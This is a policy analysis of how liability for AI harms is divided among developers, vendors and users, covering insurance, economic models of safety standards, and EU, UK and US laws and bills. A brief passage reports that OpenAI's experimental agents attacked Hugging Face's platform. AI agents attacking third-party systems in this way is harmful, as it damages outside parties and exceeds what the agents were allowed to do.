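### Insurance as an incentive

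A legislature could require the vendor to carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance, and the applicants would then get their money. Whether the vendor would take more care depends on how well the insurer can observe the vendor's precautions.

Suppose the law puts all the liability on the vendor, so the employer takes no care. An insurer that can tell whether the vendor tests its software would charge the vendor about $60,000 if it tests and $100,000 if it doesn't, plus the insurer's own expenses. Testing costs $25,000 and lowers the premium by $40,000, so the vendor tests. Shavell shows more generally that if premiums reflect care, an insured company chooses the best level of care even though it never pays damages itself.

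If the insurer cannot tell whether the vendor tests, it charges the same premium either way, and the vendor saves nothing by testing. The vendor then has less reason to take care than it would without insurance. Uninsured, it would spend $10,000 on a precaution that saved it $12,000, but once fully insured it might stop. This worry is old, and the Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether.

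Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. In the example, the vendor would take care only if its part were more than $625,000, but it has less than half of that. Shavell concludes that governments should not interfere with the liability insurance market even if insurers cannot observe care, but that analysis leaves out companies too poor to pay.

Compulsory insurance therefore depends on inspection. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI systems to become one of the most valuable services in the economy, because it requires scarce expertise in verification. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence if both miss the same errors. An insurer that relied on such checks might give a discount to every vendor whose software had the career-gap penalty.

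Insuring each company separately doesn't fix shared liability either. If the vendor owes only half the damages, a good test cuts its premium by $20,000, which is still less than the test costs. A single insurer that covered both companies for the whole loss would save $80,000 in expected claims if both took care, so it could offer them a joint discount large enough to pay for both precautions.

### The cheapest cost avoider

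Making Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider liable seems to avoid most of these problems, because a court only has to identify one company. But Shavell points out that this rule assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, so that a precaution by the other as well would be a waste.

The career-gap penalty nearly meets that assumption. If the vendor rewrites its scoring instruction, the employer gains little by looking for the same mistake. The running example doesn't meet it, because each precaution removes a different four points of risk. Putting all the liability on the company with the cheaper precaution would leave the other careless and cost $15,000 a year more than necessary if the risk recurred annually. Logue's first condition for enterprise liability has the same weakness if "the AI enterprise" is really several companies whose precautions add up.

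The cheapest cost avoider also has to be able to pay damages. If that party is the vendor with $300,000, making the vendor solely liable produces the worst result in the table. A richer employer might have taken its precaution, even though that precaution costs more.

### Minimum standards on one company or both

Instead of relying on damages, a regulator can require a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when the requirement applies to the model developer, to the company that adapts the model (here the vendor), or to both. In their basic model, events happen in this order:

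1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for each company.
2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer gets a fraction *δ* and the vendor gets 1 − *δ*.
3. The developer builds a model with safety *β*₀.
4. The vendor raises the safety to *β*₁ and sells the product for *rβ*₁, so buyers pay more for a safer product.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

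developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

vendor: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Because the cost terms are squared, each further improvement in safety costs more than the one before. Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the vendor adds 0.25 to whatever safety it receives, because beyond that point its half of the extra revenue no longer covers the cost. The developer also invests 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

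Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the current 0.5, but only from the vendor. The developer can then invest nothing and leave the vendor to meet the requirement alone. The vendor will comply because it still earns about 0.005, which is better than leaving the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

Before the regulation, the developer lost revenue if it cut its investment, because the vendor did not make up the difference. The standard forces the vendor to make it up, so the developer can cut its investment without that loss. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a badly chosen one can reduce safety by a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 cannot lower safety if both companies stay in the market.

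In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies can renegotiate the split after the 0.49 standard is announced. The developer then takes almost 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, the vendor makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that leaves both companies a share, some weak standard on the vendor backfires. They also find backfiring in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety.

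Standards on both companies can help everyone in the model. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the vendor must reach 1, each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and safety doubles. Both companies would like to make this bargain, but without the standards, an agreement between them would not hold. Each bears the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue from it, which is Holmström's problem again, so the vendor would cut back once the developer had done its part.

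"Everyone" here means the two companies, since the model does not include job applicants. It also assumes that buyers notice safety and pay for it, which is reasonable for software that crashes or gives wrong answers but much less so for unfairness to people who are not customers. If employers would pay nothing extra for fair scores, companies would not provide any fairness voluntarily, and a weak standard would have none to displace. The warning about backfiring therefore applies mainly to kinds of safety that buyers already pay for.

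### A model in which weak standards do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring when one developer supplies several competing vendors. Accidents cost the vendors money, and both the developer and the vendors can reduce them by training on more safety data. The developer's data helps every vendor but suits each product less well than that vendor's own data.

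In this model, a vendor has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. Suppose the target is 100 units. If the developer contributes 60, the vendor adds 40, and if the developer contributes 50, the vendor adds 50. A safety standard of 90 changes nothing, because the vendor would reach 100 anyway. A standard of 120 makes the vendor do more, and the developer invests at least as much as before.

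Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies agree how to split the revenue before the developer does its work, so the developer can cut back without losing any of its percentage. In Tsoy's, the companies negotiate the fee afterwards, and the developer earns more if its model saves vendors more safety work. A weak standard on vendors is therefore more dangerous where developers' payments do not depend on how safe their models are.

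In both models, developers may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, the developer bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit to vendors. When vendors also invest, a moderate safety requirement on the developer raises the industry's total profit, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

In Tsoy's main model, only the vendors pay for accidents. An appendix considers making the developer liable as well, and the effect depends on how the law does this. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from vendors to the developer, nobody's investment or profit changes. The developer charges more for access, and the vendors pay the higher fee out of what they save in damages. In the running example, expected harm is $20,000 when both companies take care, so moving half of that liability to a developer would add about $10,000 to its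 fees.

If the law instead adds *new* liability, companies invest more in safety when they can avoid most of the new cost by making their systems safer. When most of the cost is unavoidable, the business becomes less profitable, and the companies sell less and invest less in safety.

The finding that moving liability only changes fees depends on the appendix's strong assumption that the developer and each vendor negotiate the fee and the vendor's safety investment together, which lets the developer insist on a certain amount of care. As with the employer that can verify the vendor's test, who is liable matters much less when companies can write care into a contract and check it. A developer that sells access to thousands of vendors through a standard contract usually cannot do this.

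Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, which become predictably less frequent as companies add training data. For a catastrophe, moving liability could change much more than the fees. A vendor with $300,000 can lose at most that amount in a billion-dollar disaster, whereas a developer worth billions would have to pay for the damage.

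## Statutes and bills that divide liability

Legislators have begun to decide which company in an AI supply chain should pay for harm. Their rules differ in whom they make liable, what the injured person must prove and whether companies can override them by contract. Each rule also removes an excuse a company could give for not paying, though not always the most important one.

Several of these laws don't cover lost earnings, so the accountant's case is sometimes a poor test of them. A better test is the case of the patient whose kidneys failed, at a cost of $300,000, after software recommended too large a dose. Suppose the software's vendor built it on a developer's general-purpose model.

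### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Software is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

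In the dosing case, the vendor is the manufacturer. The developer is liable too if its model was a defective component that made the vendor's product defective. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it sells someone else's software under its own brand, or substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer as well.

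All these companies are jointly and severally liable. The hospital only used the software, so it isn't among them, and the patient would have to sue it under national negligence law. But even if the doctor should have caught the error, the vendor can pay her less only if she was at fault herself.

Some provisions help people who know little about the supply chain. If the patient cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable itself. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

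The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the vendor doesn't, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once she shows that it is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

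The disclosure rule is weaker against a company that knows little. A vendor that never tested its software has no results to disclose, and one in Workday's position could argue that the data belongs to its customers. The presumption for complex cases is more useful here because it doesn't depend on what the vendor recorded.

Two defences matter most for AI. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is much harder to prove than the manufacturer's own ignorance. The maker of a component is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. For example, if the developer's model was sound but the vendor prompted it to favour high doses, only the vendor would be liable.

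No contract can limit what a company owes the patient, but companies can agree on who finally bears the cost. For example, the vendor could promise to reimburse the developer. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software component can also agree to waive any claim against the supplier, though the patient could still sue the supplier directly.

### Harms the Directive leaves out

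The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. According to its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

The accountant therefore can't use it to recover the wages she would have earned. If the rejections caused a medically recognized depression, she could in principle claim for treatment and earnings lost through the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that an unfair score makes software unsafe. She keeps her rights under discrimination law.

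AI agents that spend money raise the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its agent.

Harm during testing is another gap in the Directive, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. The Directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under it after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked its platform.

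EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and until a country does so, a victim there generally cannot rely on it against a company. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland, for instance, will not accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

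### Article 25 of the AI Act and a withdrawn directive

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties that regulators enforce, but it does not entitle victims to damages. Article 25 determines who has the duties of a "provider", the Act's term for the company that develops a system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company takes on those duties if it rebrands someone else's system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. Hiring is a high-risk use, so a vendor that adapts a general-purpose system for hiring has a provider's duties even if it did not build the original system.

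Amendments passed in 2026 give such a vendor more help. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers, including model developers, covering the information and assistance the providers need to comply. Without these requirements, a small vendor could seldom negotiate such terms. But the developer can share only what it knows, so the requirements wouldn't reveal a career-gap penalty that nobody had looked for.

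The same amendments postponed the rules for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one has been published so far for high-risk systems. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive, because breaking a relevant safety rule creates a presumption of defect only once that rule applies.

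The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have helped the accountant, but withdrew it in 2025. For claims based on fault, the directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault caused what its AI did.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Their argument may hold for prevention,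 but fines paid to a regulator do not compensate victims.

### Naming someone in advance

Some rules assign responsibility for a failure before it happens. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior people in financial firms personally responsible for particular parts of the business, much like Thompson's overseers, so it is hard for them to claim later that a problem there wasn't their job. If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalize a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

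A manager can still say that an outside supplier built the model. According to Reed and colleagues, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned in a 2026 review that delegating decisions to AI agents could make it harder to identify who is responsible. Reed and colleagues expect Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would give those providers some of the governance duties that banks have.

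Reed and colleagues point out that rules relying on monitoring can also reward a firm for not monitoring. A named manager has the same incentive unless failing to monitor is itself a breach.

There is little good evidence that the regime changed behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, most of the firms surveyed said it had. But they were answering their own regulator, and the survey measured their opinions rather than misconduct.

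Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every approved self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the car drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

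In the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator. The British immunity would not have covered the operator, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch the road. The British government's 2025 timetable put full implementation of the scheme in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach inside model developers. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. That should make it harder for those people to say they lacked the means to act, but the code does not make anyone responsible for the whole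 supply chain.

### American laws on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. For example, the vendor of an employer's ranking software can still blame the employer and the developer.

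*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar rule for employers that Connecticut passed in SB 5. Since 1 October 2026, an employer's use of automated hiring technology has been no defence to a discrimination claim under state law. The state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

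These laws remove an excuse that already tended to fail. A Canadian tribunal rejected it when Air Canada used it, and the Dutch data protection authority did the same with the country's tax authority, whose scoring system had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The accountant faces a more serious obstacle when one company blames another, and neither American law removes it.

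In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with SB 26-189. The old law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Mills describes the two laws together as imposing that standard, which is weak evidence that the new law kept it.

Since July 2023, New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for repeat violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller found that enforcement had been ineffective, with complaints misrouted and employers' published audits reviewed only superficially.

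The AI LEAD Act, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, while deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. The bill would also prohibit contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

Interest in liability grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

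### A model bill that starts with the developer

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that any US state could adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, objects to contracts that shift liability from developers to companies with little ability to test or fix an AI model.

Section 5 treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. The definition covers models that can work in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death or other serious harm without meaningful human control. A developer can avoid liability only by proving that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm.

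Ordinary prompts and routine fine-tuning do not count as such an alteration. In the hiring example, the developer would therefore remain the manufacturer even though the vendor told the model to score "steady recent experience". The EU Directive, by contrast, would let the developer blame the vendor's design. The bill's approach makes sense for flaws that only the developer can find, but the career-gap penalty is not one of them.

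Section 6 makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and their conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. But each is liable only "to the extent" that its conduct caused the harm, which a defendant could read as limiting its liability to its own share.

Courts would divide final liability among the companies according to how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, how close it was to the harm, and how much access it had to information about the risks. Considering access rather than knowledge is useful because a developer that could have tested its model would not reduce its share by choosing not to.

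The same section makes any promise to indemnify a frontier developer unenforceable. The vendor would no longer have to cover the developer, but the employer's promise to cover the vendor would survive, so the vendor could still pass its own share on to the employer. Another clause invalidates contract terms that limit claims under the act. It might also invalidate caps on what one company can recover from another, but the wording is unclear.

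Courts deciding whether a model is defective under section 7 would consider its testing, safety procedures and human controls. A control that people cannot realistically use would not be enough to defeat a claim. That would weaken the argument that a recruiter with 400 applications could have overruled the software.

Developers must also keep test results, incident reports and other safety records for at least six years. If a developer fails to produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Because a developer that never tested has no results to produce, this rule more directly reduces the advantage of not testing than the EU's disclosure rule does. But the duty applies only to frontier developers, so it would not cover the vendor that never tested its scores.

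The accountant would probably gain little from the bill, because it works through state product liability law, which seldom compensates people who have lost only earnings. The bill leaves her discrimination claims intact.

### Shielding users

*Whodunit?*, an article by Pearson, a law student at Arizona State University, proposes that a person who uses AI should not be liable for a wrong the AI committed unless she was at least reckless. This protection would not cover users with technical expertise in AI, those who had already seen the same model do something similar, or those who deliberately chose a model designed to be dangerous.

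Liability would move to the company that brought the AI to market, even if another company developed it. Pearson argues that companies know which uses go wrong and can block those specifically, while users worried about liability would avoid many harmless uses.

The shield is reasonable for Pearson's example of an elderly blogger who unknowingly repeats a chatbot's false statement, but it is less suitable for businesses. If it covered employers, the company that bought the ranking software would have less reason to sample the low-ranked files, a precaution that only the company can take.

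Making developers pay also has critics. Pearson cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who calls strict liability "too blunt an instrument" for AI that learns, and Alicia Lai, who argues that it would make manufacturers too cautious and deprive society of useful products. Pearson himself expects competition and the promise of profits to keep companies developing AI under any liability rule.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, object to placing the full regulatory burden on any single party, because that party would be responsible for things it neither knew about nor controlled. The model bill partly meets this objection by letting a developer recover from other companies their shares of the liability, but the developer recovers nothing from a company that has gone bankrupt.

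### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is liable | Who must prove what | Can a contract undo it? | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, importers, some distributors | Victim: defect, harm and causation, with help from presumptions | Not against the victim, but companies can shift the cost among themselves | "The user should have caught it" |
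| AI Act, Article 25 | The provider, to regulators | Regulator: a breach | No | "We only adapted it" |
| California AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | As under existing law | Existing law applies | "The AI did it" |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers | Applicant: discrimination under existing law | Existing law applies | "The AI did it" |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, some deployers | Victim: a defect or inadequate warning that caused harm | Not by unreasonable limits on liability | "Software isn't a product" |
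| Model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Victim: defect and causation. Developer: any substantial alteration | Not to indemnify the developer | "The vendor's prompt caused it" |
| User shield (proposal) | The company that marketed the AI, and reckless users | Victim: recklessness or an exception, to reach a user | Companies can indemnify each other | None, and it gives users a new one |
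| Senior Managers Regime | Named managers, to regulators | Regulator: no reasonable steps | No | "It wasn't my job" |
| Automated Vehicles Act | A named company, to regulators, while insurers pay victims | Victim: the car caused the accident while driving itself | Only in narrow cases | "The driver should have been watching" |

The differences matter most when one company cannot pay. Suppose the vendor of the dosing software is bankrupt and uninsured, the developer's model was defective, and a court puts 50% of the responsibility on the vendor, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the developer.

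Under the EU Directive, the developer owes the patient the full $300,000, unless it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design. If the developer proves this, the patient has to sue the hospital for negligence.

The model bill would let her collect the full amount from either the developer or the hospital, if courts read it as imposing full joint and several liability. If the developer paid, it could recover at least the hospital's $90,000 share. The developer would then bear up to $210,000, although it was responsible for only $60,000 of the harm.

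Under Pearson's proposal, the vendor is liable because it brought the software to market. If the shield protected both the doctor and the hospital, the patient would recover nothing, even though half the responsibility belonged to organizations that could pay. The developer would also have no reason to check whether the vendors it supplies are insured.
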